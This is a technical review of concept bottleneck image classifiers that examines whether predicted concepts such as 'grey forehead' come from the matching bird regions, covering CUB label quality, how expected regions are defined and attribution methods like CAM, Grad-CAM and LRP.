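# Checking whether a model predicts visual concepts from the right image regions

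## What concept bottleneck models predict, and from where

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first predicts a set of concepts people can name, such as "grey forehead" or "curved beak", and then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form and tested it on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species. The concepts are meant to explain the class prediction. A radiologist or a birder can check which concepts led to it and overrule any that look wrong.

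This works only if the probability a model gives a concept comes from the visible evidence for that concept. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows a case where it did not. A standard CBM gave the concept "forehead::gray" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird. Huang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction, and the map concentrated on the bird's underpart. When they removed the head from the photograph and ran the model again, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so the model still gave a high probability to a grey forehead when no forehead was visible. This is a single image, picked to make a point, and heat maps have their own faults, but the result of removing the head does not depend on the heat map.

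### The bird dataset

The name "forehead::gray" comes from Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB), the standard dataset for testing CBMs on images. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker, not a birding expert, marked 312 attributes as present or absent and recorded a certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). CUB also gives the pixel positions of 15 body parts and flags whether each part is visible. Researchers can use these part keypoints to compare where a concept should be visible with where its score came from.

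Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy, since one worker would call a belly red where another called it rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species still had after the vote, which left 112. Most later work uses these 112 concepts, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into 28 groups by body part. Because the vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, a label can mark a leg colour as present in a photograph that shows no leg.

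### From pixels to concepts to a class

The first component of a CBM is the backbone, usually an ordinary vision network that its developers have already trained on a large image collection. It turns the image into a feature map $z$, a grid of $H_z \times W_z$ positions with a vector of $D$ numbers at each. Average pooling then replaces the whole grid by one vector, the mean over all positions:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{H_z W_z} \sum_{u,v} z(u,v)$$

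The concept predictor takes $\bar z$ and outputs a score for each concept. The class predictor takes those scores and outputs a probability for each class.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss penalises scores that disagree with the concept labels, and the task loss penalises wrong classes. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- An independent CBM trains the class predictor on the true concept labels, separately from the concept predictor.
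- A sequential CBM trains the concept predictor first, then trains the class predictor on its outputs.
- A joint CBM trains everything at once, minimising $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

On CUB, the joint version with $\lambda = 0.01$ misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent version and 24.3% for the sequential version. A standard classifier trained without concepts misclassified 17.5%. The bottleneck lowers accuracy somewhat, but not by much if the task loss can shape the concept scores.

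On CUB, the class predictor is a single linear layer, so a person can follow how it scores a species by listing the terms in a weighted sum of concept scores. Huang and colleagues give such a list for a photograph of a glaucous-winged gull, using their own model, which ends in the same kind of layer. "Forehead::white" had a probability of 0.82 and a weight of 0.97, "wing::grey" had 0.87 and 0.90, and "belly::pattern" had 0.85 and 0.88. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives contributions of about 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75.

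Nothing comparable exists for the path from pixels to concepts, which runs through all the layers of the backbone. Pooling makes it worse. Suppose the concept predictor is also linear, with a weight vector $w_j$ for concept $j$. Its score before any squashing into a probability is then, up to a constant,

$$w_j \cdot \bar z = \frac{1}{H_z W_z} \sum_{u,v} w_j \cdot z(u,v)$$

This sum weights every position equally, so shuffling the positions of the feature map would not change the score. A strong response at the belly raises the score for "grey forehead" as much as the same response at the forehead. Neither loss includes a term for location, so training does not directly favor one position over another. Huang and colleagues speculate that this mixing of regions is why concepts end up depending on the wrong regions. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025)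 states more generally that CBMs implicitly assume a concept's representation locates the concept as well as detecting it.

### What a misplaced concept costs the user

The first kind of user only reads the model's output. The model outputs "grey forehead, 86%", and the user checks the photograph and sees that the forehead is grey. This shows only that the output was right. If the score came from the underpart, the user has learned nothing about why the model chose the species, and will have no warning that the score may be wrong for a bird with the same forehead and a different belly.

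In what Koh and colleagues call a test-time intervention, a user replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, and the class predictor recomputes the class. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain how this can go wrong in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A class predictor trained on the model's own concept scores learns to use whatever information those scores carry. If the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image, the class predictor learns to treat it as evidence of species. A user who inspects the beak and overwrites the score is then supplying a number that means something different from what it meant in training.

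Saralajew and colleagues did not measure interventions, so they have not tested this argument. Koh and colleagues did measure them, and their results are more encouraging. Simulated corrections on CUB raised accuracy substantially, though a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The gain was greater for the independent CBM, whose class predictor was trained on true labels, than for the sequential and joint ones. That fits the argument, but Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the makeshift way they had to set the corrected values. They also call the results optimistic, because they took the corrections from the species-wide labels and assumed an expert who makes no mistakes.

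### Five variants

Several later designs alter the standard CBM, and the tests of location cover most of them. A standard, or soft, CBM passes concept probabilities to the class predictor, so 0.71 and 0.93 can lead to different classes. A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones, so both values become 1, or "present". According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), the hard CBM of Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also predicts concepts in sequence to model the correlations between them, and adds a side channel for information the concepts leave out.

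Two variants do not need the usual concept labels. A label-free CBM gets its list of concepts from the language model GPT-3 and replaces human annotators with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. A post-hoc CBM represents each concept as a direction in the feature space of an already trained network and scores an image by projecting the image's features onto those directions. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) counts both among the models that reveal which concepts they use but not which image regions support them.

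The other two change how the model represents a concept. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number and passes the vectors to the class predictor. The user still sees one score per concept, but the class predictor receives more information than that score. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) treats each concept's vector as a draw from a normal distribution, which improves the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Neither change by itself ties a concept to an image region.

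### Accuracy, locality, spurious correlation and leakage

Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly on held-out images. It is high on CUB, where the joint model of Koh and colleagues got 3.1% of the labels wrong. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the validation images share them. A correct prediction also doesn't establish that the model used the right part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heat maps for images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern" the map covered the whole bird, and for "leg color" three different methods all missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing heat-map methods may be ill-suited to CBMs.

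Raman and colleagues define the local region of a concept in an image as a smallest set of features that suffices to predict it. A model respects locality if its score for the concept depends only on that region. In their example, they blacked out the bird's tail in a CUB photograph, and the model's prediction for tail colour did not change. They conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the body or head. Locality cannot be tested for a concept that concerns the whole image, because nothing lies outside its region, and Raman and colleagues set such concepts aside.

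A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data and may fail elsewhere. Koh and colleagues built one into their TravelingBirds dataset. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one kind of place for each species, then changed which place went with which species in the test images. An ordinary classifier got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, and the joint CBM in 48.2%. The CBM's concept error was 6.9%, about twice its error on the original photographs. The CBM made fewer species errors than the ordinary classifier because several species share each concept, so no concept is tied to a single background.

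Raman and colleagues distinguish research on spurious correlations, which tests whether a model will generalise, from research on locality, which tests whether its explanation is true. If chest colour and tail colour were perfectly correlated in birds, a model could infer tail colour from the chest without losing accuracy, but its explanation would wrongly imply that it had used the tail.

They also claim that locality can fail even when the data contain no shortcuts. To test this, they made images with a triangle or a square at each of several locations, each shape chosen independently of the others. Their seven-layer concept predictors reached perfect concept accuracy, but adversarially changing only the pixels outside a concept's region could move that concept's score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

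This result is weaker than it looks, because changes of that kind can produce images unlike any in the training set. When Raman and colleagues masked regions instead, hiding the relevant shape changed the seven-layer model's score by 0.50, while hiding an irrelevant one changed it by 0.05. So irrelevant regions could influence the model, but it did not ordinarily depend on them. On CUB, the same comparison gave nearly equal changes of 0.113 and 0.107, probably because of correlations between body parts.

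Concept leakage, finally, concerns what information a score carries, wherever in the image it came from. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the form that involves the class as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The model's representation $\hat C_i$ of a concept reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. Margeloiu and colleagues found a stark case in the knee x-rays. They trained joint CBMs with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept the true value gave an error of 0.80 on a four-level grade running from 0 to 3. The joint CBM, supposedly limited to the same concept, had an error of 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it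 reached with all ten. The independent CBM stayed at 0.79.

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that a hard CBM cannot leak by definition, since its concepts are trained separately from the task and reach the class predictor as binary values. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concludes that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, some leakage may be necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable.

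Leakage and locality need separate tests. A "curved beak" score that depended only on the beak could still leak if its exact value varied with beak details that distinguish species but that "curved" does not describe. Conversely, when Raman and colleagues applied two existing measures of impurity in concept scores to their shape models, neither showed notable impurity at any depth, even though the models' sensitivity to pixels outside the concept's region varied widely. Adding a direct connection from the input to the class, a known remedy for leakage, did not fix locality either. Concept predictors with five and seven layers remained almost fully vulnerable to adversarial changes elsewhere in the image.

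## Deciding which image region each concept should come from

To test whether a "tail colour" score comes from the tail, someone must first decide which pixels count as the tail. The expected region of a concept is the part of the image a person would inspect to decide whether the concept is present. This region is clear from the name for "grey forehead" but not for "medium-sized bird", and for many concepts in between, two careful people could draw different regions.

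### Minimal sets of features

Raman and colleagues define the region without reference to what a person would inspect. They number the features of an image from 1 to $m$, where the features of a photograph are its pixel values. The local region of concept $j$ in image $x^{(i)}$ is

$$\mathcal L_j(x^{(i)}) \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\},$$

a minimal set of features needed to fully predict the concept. "Minimal" means that the set is enough by itself and would stop being enough if it lost any member.

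Requiring minimality causes problems when an image contains more evidence than a model needs. In Raman and colleagues' example, the region for "red fruit" is the whole foreground and none of the background. But one cherry is enough to show that a photograph contains red fruit, so the whole foreground isn't minimal. A photograph of two cherries has at least two minimal sets, one for each cherry. "Brown wing" has the same problem when both of a bird's wings are in view. A test that accepted only one wing would fail a model that sensibly used the other. Accepting both wings avoids this but gives up minimality.

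The word "predict" causes a second problem. If every white-chested bird in a dataset also has a white tail, the chest pixels are enough to predict the tail's colour, so under a literal reading of the definition they could be its local region. Raman and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they also say that features outside the region don't affect whether the concept is truly present. But that is a claim about what "tail colour" means, which a person has to supply, and they make it explicit by specifying an expected region.

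The local region of a global concept is the full set $\{1, \dots, m\}$, and Raman and colleagues set such concepts aside. Saralajew and colleagues likewise leave the CUB concepts for size, overall shape and primary colour out of their location test. Judging size from a photograph may require something outside the bird, such as a leaf for scale. Other concepts cover several parts without being global. Saralajew and colleagues assign head pattern to the crown, forehead and nape, and underparts to the belly and breast. They assign the upper side of the tail to the tail and the back, which is lenient because a model that used only the back could pass.

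### From annotations to regions

Datasets mark locations in three main ways. A keypoint is a single pixel position. It is easy to collect but doesn't show how far the part extends. A bounding box gives an extent, but its corners usually contain background or a neighbouring part. A segmentation assigns individual pixels to an object or part. It comes closest to the expected region but takes the most work to draw.

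CUB marks each part with a keypoint, so researchers have to choose how much of the surrounding image to count as that part. For their masking test, Raman and colleagues take every pixel within 0.3 of the image width from the part's keypoint. On a square image, a circle of that radius covers about 28% of the area, enough to include much of a small bird. They therefore keep only the pixels that are closer to this part's centre than to any other's, and this second rule does more than the distance limit to separate neighbouring parts.

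Saralajew and colleagues use a much smaller region in their main location test. They first crop the image around the bird, then accept any location within about 34 pixels of the keypoint in an image 224 pixels wide. This disc covers about 7% of the image. For the same belly, the two regions differ in area by a factor of up to four. The larger region is safer for hiding a part completely and the smaller one for checking where a response peaked, so their results are not interchangeable.

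For Common Objects in Context (COCO), a dataset of everyday scenes, Raman and colleagues use the dataset's own object boxes as the expected regions. The concepts are the presence of objects such as bowls and spoons, so the boxes fit them fairly well, though less well when objects overlap. The box around a fruit bowl also contains the fruit, so a model that inferred the bowl from the apples would still be using pixels inside the expected region.

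A dataset without part locations needs new annotation. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) marked points and boxes on 300 images from each of three datasets covering birds, other animals and cars. Their concepts combine an attribute with a part, as in "striped blue wing", and they marked each part once instead of marking each concept separately. This saves a lot of labour, but "striped wing" and "blue wing" then share a box, so the test cannot show whether the model confuses pattern with colour. They also marked the lesion on 100 images of skin disease, where the test can separate lesion from background but not one lesion concept from another.

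Someone must also decide which concepts are present in each image, because a bird without a blue wing has no correct region for that concept. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to do this. They told it to count partial matches and to lean towards "present" if unsure. A mostly white tail with some grey would count as "solid white".

Jeon and colleagues checked this choice by repeating the evaluation on all of CUB with its human labels and part points. The three models ranked in the same order on location, but the share of each model's top concepts that counted as present fell from 76.6% to 62.8% for their own model and from 44.7% to 23.7% for a label-free CBM. The repeat also used a different list of concepts, so GPT-4o's tendency to mark concepts as present too readily may explain only part of the drop.

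### When the part is out of view

If a photograph shows a crow from the front with its tail hidden, a model that outputs "black tail" is almost certainly right about the crow, but its prediction can't have come from the tail. People disagree about whether this is a failure.

Raman and colleagues count inferring tail colour from the chest as a failure of explanation, however accurate it is. This also makes the tail-colour score less robust, because the inference will go wrong on birds whose chest and tail colours don't match in the usual way. Yet Raman and colleagues concede in an appendix that when the tail is hidden, predicting its colour requires something like the chest colour. A defender of the model could add that birders make such inferences all the time, and that a model trained on class-level labels, which mark the tail as black in every crow photograph, has learned what its training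 rewarded.

I think most of this dispute comes from two readings of the same concept name.

"Black tail" can mean that the bird has a black tail or that the photograph shows one. When the tail is hidden, the model can legitimately infer the concept under the first meaning, with no particular region required, but its score should be low under the second. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) uses the second meaning, instructing annotators to mark only attributes they could directly see and leave out any others the object might have.

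The second reading suits an explanation better because the user can check it against the photograph. The first is acceptable if the user knows that the value may be inferred. Under either reading, the model should use a part that is clearly visible, like the grey forehead in the example from Huang and colleagues.

### How well CUB's labels match its photographs

CUB has labels for both readings: the worker's own marks for each photograph (instance-level labels) and the majority vote for the species (class-level labels). Saralajew and colleagues compared the two for the 112 standard concepts. For image $i$ and concept $c$, let $\hat y_{i,c}$ be the worker's label, $y_c$ the class-level label for that image's species, and $\kappa_{i,c}$ the worker's certainty from 1 to 4. They computed

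$$\text{Agreement}(t) = P(\hat y_{i,c} = y_c \mid \kappa_{i,c} \ge t).$$

The labels agree on about 82% of all pairs. Keeping only the pairs with certainty 4 discards nearly half of them and raises agreement to only about 84%.

These figures partly reflect chance, because two sets of labels that are mostly "absent" will often agree. The 28 groups average four concepts each, so if about one concept per group were true of any bird, two unrelated sets of labels would agree on 62.5% of pairs.

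In 64–65% of the disagreements, or roughly 12% of all pairs, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". In about 6% of all pairs, the class-level label is "present" but the worker did not mark the concept.

Saralajew and colleagues give three causes. The first is visibility. Pose, occlusion or low resolution can hide a feature typical of the species, but the class-level label still marks it as present. Wing and tail concepts are hidden especially often, and groups that are hard to see have lower agreement. The second is majority voting, which erases variation within a species. If most photographs of a species show red males, a brown female gets the label "red" and loses the label "brown". The third is that only one worker labelled each photograph, so mistakes went uncorrected. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker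 marked body and tail concepts as present.

Voting and worker error probably account for more of the mismatch than visibility does, although the paper calls visibility a primary driver of the noise. Hidden parts directly explain only the cases where the class-level label marks a concept and the worker doesn't, and these are the minority of disagreements. Discarding uncertain labels should also remove many cases of hidden parts, yet it barely improves agreement.

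The audit also changes how to interpret high concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model following the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels on only about 82% of pairs, and that a model can score well above this only by using cues to the species. Standard CBMs reach about 95%. However, this argument assumes that the workers' labels are correct. Where a worker made a mistake and the class-level label is right, a model that read the photograph correctly would score above 82% without any shortcut. The true limit for such a model is therefore higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

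One of their results supports this. A standard CBM trained on instance-level labels matched 80.0% of those labels on held-out images, but 84.1% of the class-level labels, which it had never been trained on. The workers' individual mistakes may have cancelled out during training, and the model may also have learned cues to the species. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Saralajew and colleagues do find that the choice of labels affects which image regions a model uses, with class-level labels shifting a patch-based model's focus towards the head.

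### Where people look when they judge an attribute

The definition of the expected region depends on what a person would inspect, which an eye tracker can measure, but few studies have measured this for named attributes. The most direct study is by Murrugarra-Llerena and Kovashka (2017), in *Learning Attributes from Human Gaze*. They asked 14 participants whether a given attribute was present in a photograph, gave them two seconds to look and answer, and recorded where they looked. The study covered eight face attributes and five shoe attributes, with 60 images per attribute and an average of 2.5 gaze recordings per question.

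Most of the attributes had names that don't make their location obvious, such as "formal" or "attractive". Murrugarra-Llerena and Kovashka pooled the gaze on images that participants had judged to have the attribute, laid a 15-by-15 grid over it, and kept the cells that had attracted attention. They then sorted these images into five clusters and built a separate template for each. For "open" shoes, some templates covered the back of the shoe, one covered the front, and one covered the whole shoe. The expected region for an attribute can therefore depend on the object, so using one fixed region per concept name would be wrong for some images.

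Gaze has limits as a reference. People may look at a face's eyes out of habit, whatever the question, and may take in a colour without looking straight at it. The templates also suit photographs in which the object keeps a similar position, but the position of birds varies from photograph to photograph.

Other gaze studies give only indirect evidence of where people look to judge a concept. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021) recorded gaze on CUB photographs while participants told species apart, and found that they looked at the body parts whose attributes differed most between the two species. This shows which parts distinguish the species, but not where someone looks to judge "striped wing". *Gaze Embeddings* (2017) also had participants tell classes apart. In *Predicting the Category and Attributes of Visual Search Targets* (2016), participants searched for a named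 attribute such as "floral", but in collages of 20 images, so their gaze mainly shows which image they considered. For CUB's concepts, researchers still take the expected region from the concept's name and the nearest keypoint.

### Choosing concepts and images to test

- Assign each concept to its parts before looking at any heat map, and drop the concepts that have no part. For eyes, legs and wings, accept either side. Saralajew and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest visible one.
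- For the location test, keep an image only if the concept is present, the worker's certainty is at least 3 and the keypoint is visible. Saralajew and colleagues also required the model to predict the concept, which left about 68,000 image-concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels.
- That last requirement excludes false positives, so build a second set of images in which the concept is absent. Put images with hidden parts in a third set, and decide beforehand whether a high score there counts as an error.
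- Where the class-level and instance-level labels disagree, look at the photograph. A second person's judgement is worth having, since CUB has only one per image.
- Apply the model's own cropping and resizing to the annotations, then check visibility again. A random crop can cut off a tail that CUB flags as visible.
- Include birds whose neighbouring parts differ, such as a white belly below a dark breast. If both are white, a model can read the wrong one and still predict the concept correctly.
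- Try more than one region size and report results for each part separately. A disc that is too generous for a beak may be too small for a wing.

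## Mapping where a concept prediction came from

Once the expected region is settled, the next step is to find out which parts of the image the model's concept score came from. A concept map shows how much each position in the image contributed to that score. Some architectures allow these contributions to be calculated exactly, at least as far back as the feature map. In others they have to be estimated, and two methods can give different estimates for the same prediction.

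### One contribution per grid cell

In a standard CBM whose concept predictor is a single linear layer on average-pooled features, the concept score is already a sum over grid cells. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this fact to map class scores and called the method class activation mapping (CAM). The same algebra works for concepts. Let $w_{j,d}$ be the weight that concept $j$ gives to channel $d$ (the $d$-th of the $D$ numbers at each position, written $z_d(u,v)$), and let $b_j$ be a constant bias. If the cells share the bias equally, the score $s_j$ before any squashing into a probability splits into one contribution per cell:

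$$s_j = \sum_{u,v} m_j(u,v), \qquad m_j(u,v) = \frac{w_j \cdot z(u,v) + b_j}{H_z W_z}.$$

Zhou and colleagues left the bias out. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, divide it equally among the cells, as above, so that the cells add up to the score. They point out that a large bias can otherwise leave every cell with the same sign. Dividing the bias equally affects which cells count as evidence against the concept, but not which cell is highest.

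Suppose a model has a 2×2 grid with two channels, and "grey forehead" has weights $(2, -1)$ and a bias of $-0.4$. Each cell then gets a quarter of its weighted sum and a quarter of the bias:

| Cell | Feature vector | Weighted sum | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (head) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.15 |
| Top right | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.35 |
| Bottom left (belly) | (4, 0) | 8 | 1.90 |
| Bottom right (tail) | (1, 2) | 0 | −0.10 |

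The contributions add up to a score of 1.6, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 83%. The user sees "grey forehead, 83%", but almost all of the score came from the belly cell. The contributions can be read as shares of the score but not of the probability, because the sigmoid isn't linear.

Splitting a prediction exactly into contributions from each cell requires a linear predictor, but not pooling. If the weights differ by position, each cell's contribution is calculated with its own weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared pooled and position-specific predictors using linear probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a concept in an existing network's activations. Post-hoc CBMs can get their concept directions from such probes. For "building", the maps of position-specific probes often highlighted an upper corner of the image, perhaps because the corner indicated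 whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Probes on pooled features did this much less. Huang and colleagues suspect that pooling causes misplaced concepts, but removing it can lead the predictor to rely on another shortcut.

Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any examples of the target concept, using images that an earlier probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. Across 148 concepts, these probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

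### Gradient methods and relevance propagation

Many networks have more than one linear layer after the feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, handle these by replacing the weights with gradients averaged over the grid:

$$\alpha_{j,d} = \frac{1}{H_z W_z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial z_d(u,v)}, \qquad G_j(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_d \alpha_{j,d}\, z_d(u,v)\Big).$$

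The maximum removes negative evidence from the map. For a pooled linear layer, the gradient is $w_{j,d}/(H_z W_z)$ at every position, so averaging it over positions leaves it unchanged. Up to a constant factor, Grad-CAM then matches the positive part of CAM and of the exact split with the bias left out.

If the gradient varies across the grid, averaging it can highlight places the model did not use. Suppose one channel on a four-cell grid responds equally to the head and the belly, and the predictor gives it a weight of 4 at the head and 0 in the other cells. Only the head affects the score, but Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1 and highlights both regions equally. Draelos and Carin (2020) avoid this in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before summing over channels. They prove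 that the resulting map, HiResCAM, is faithful for networks that end in one fully connected layer. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM made it look as if a model had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the image.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses another problem. In Grad-CAM, a channel that responds over a large area can outweigh one that responds over a small area. In the paper's example, three patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions get weights in those proportions. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and weights the positive ones by a factor calculated from higher derivatives, which evens out the channels' contributions.

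Grad-CAM++ can make objects more complete on the map, but it departs from the exact split. For a pooled linear layer, its formula gives a channel with positive weight $w$ and mean activation $\bar z$ a new weight proportional to $w/(2 + w\bar z)$, and sets negative weights to zero. In the 2×2 example, the second channel drops out, and the head, background, belly and tail appear in the proportions 1 : 0 : 4 : 1. The tail now looks as important as the head, although the tail's weighted sum was zero. Grad-CAM++ is therefore a poor choice for this architecture, where the exact split is available without extra computation.

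Other methods trace the score back to individual pixels. Gradient saliency uses the size of $\partial s_j/\partial x_p$ to measure how much the score would change if pixel $p$ changed slightly, which is not the same as the pixel's contribution. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.

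Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. In its basic rule, a unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'k}}\, R_k,$$

so each unit $k$ in the later layer divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they sent it. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Other versions stabilise the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently, and the choice of version affects the map.

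### The first maps of concept bottleneck models

Margeloiu and colleagues made their maps with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, for joint and independent CBMs trained on CUB. The whole-bird map for "wing pattern" was an average of separate maps for solid, spotted and striped. Each of those already covered the whole bird, so the averaging did not cause the spread. The independent model's maps were just as broad, even though its concept predictor was trained without a task loss. But they showed only example images and did not measure how often the maps missed the relevant part.

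In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four CBMs on CUB with VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutional ones. Concept accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 96.9%. The LRP maps generally spread over the whole bird, with strong relevance most often at the eye. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were nearly identical, even though the concepts describe different parts. Another photograph did not show the bill, but the models still predicted that it was shorter than the head.

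Furby and colleagues measured the distance from each map's highest point to the part's keypoint. With LRP on the independent model, this distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. The average was about the same with plain gradient saliency and around a third larger with integrated gradients.

A distance of 100 pixels is a poor result. If bird parts were spread evenly across the image, a map that always peaked at the exact centre would miss them by about 114 pixels on average. Birds tend to be near the middle of photographs, so the actual miss would be smaller. Furby and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their result gives little evidence that the maps found the right part.

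If the model uses the whole bird, a faithful map should peak far from the keypoint in many images, so the shorter distances they count in favour of LRP wouldn't show that it is the better method. Distance from the part depends on both the model and the mapping method, so a large distance can't show which was at fault.

Part of the similarity between maps could also come from LRP itself. In the first seven layers, Furby and colleagues used a version that passes relevance back only through positive contributions, which may favour the same strong features whatever the concept. However, Huang and colleagues' head-removal example and Raman and colleagues' masking of CUB photographs, which changed the image instead of mapping it, suggest that the model also contributes.

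Furby and colleagues' map for "dagger-shaped bill" covered the bill in a photograph of an elegant tern. But the model used the same features to predict other concepts in the photograph. Anyone who saw only the bill map would have wrongly concluded that the model predicted each concept from the matching part of the bird.

### From grid cells to image regions

Even an exact split is exact only for the feature map. Papers usually show the result as an overlay on the photograph, and the two steps from feature map to overlay can each mislead.

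The first is enlargement. A ResNet, a common type of vision network, typically turns a 224-pixel-wide image into a 7×7 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. A bird's eye and the base of its beak can easily share a cell. Smooth enlargement turns these 49 numbers into a heat map that looks much more precise, but the centre of the highest cell may still be 16 pixels off in each direction. Zhou and colleagues blamed a 7×7 grid for poor localisation in one network. They removed some of its later layers to get a 14×14 grid and added a new layer. The error in locating objects, with five guesses allowed, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

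The second step is to assume that each cell describes the pixels underneath it. But a cell's receptive field is usually much larger than the cell. Saralajew and colleagues note that in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two common backbones for CBMs, the receptive field covers most or all of the image. The "belly" vector in the 2×2 example could therefore contain information about the head. Setting that vector to zero would lower the score by 2.0 (the 1.90 in the table also includes the cell's share of the bias, which would remain). Blanking the belly in the photograph might lower the score by a different amount, because that would change the other cells too. Huang and colleagues also warn that deep networks don't guarantee that the feature map aligns with the image, and their model adds losses to encourage alignment.

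A wide receptive field shows only that distant pixels can influence a cell, not how much they do. A map that peaks on either the belly or the forehead therefore doesn't prove whether the model used the forehead.

Another problem concerns what the model found at the highlighted position. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) studied ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares learned part-prototypes with every cell of the feature map. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the best-matching region next to the training patch that the prototype came from. The user is supposed to see that the two look alike.

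Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three backbones. They added faint noise, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, to selected patches of test images. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph. With the noise added, it matched the stomach even more strongly, although the photograph looked the same to a person. The network still classified all the altered images correctly, so the shift could not be detected from its accuracy.

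In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEGs. The resulting networks found strong, sensible-looking matches in compressed test images of those species, but the similarity scores dropped sharply on the uncompressed versions. The networks had relied partly on compression artefacts, which the explanation could not show.

The noise experiment required deliberate tampering, but the JPEG effect could occur by accident in a dataset that combines several sources. Huang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that feature maps line up with images. The work supports a somewhat different point, since the noise was in the same patches whose similarity the noise was meant to change. The location on the map could be right while the claim that the two patches look alike was wrong. Therefore, a CBM's "grey forehead" map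 centred on the forehead doesn't show that the model used the forehead's grey colour.

### Maps that survive random weights

Some maps follow the outline of an object regardless of what the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and compared the maps before and after. They randomized the weights all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In another version of the test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels.

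*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that blocks negative signals during the backward pass. Draelos and Carin add the gradient multiplied by the input to the failures, and list plain gradient saliency and Grad-CAM among the methods that passed.

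This matters for the early CBM studies because a method that traces the bird would produce a whole-bird map for every concept. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the difference between the input image and a baseline image, so some of the bird's outline may appear in its maps. Margeloiu and colleagues' plain gradient maps are less open to this objection, and they also missed the leg.

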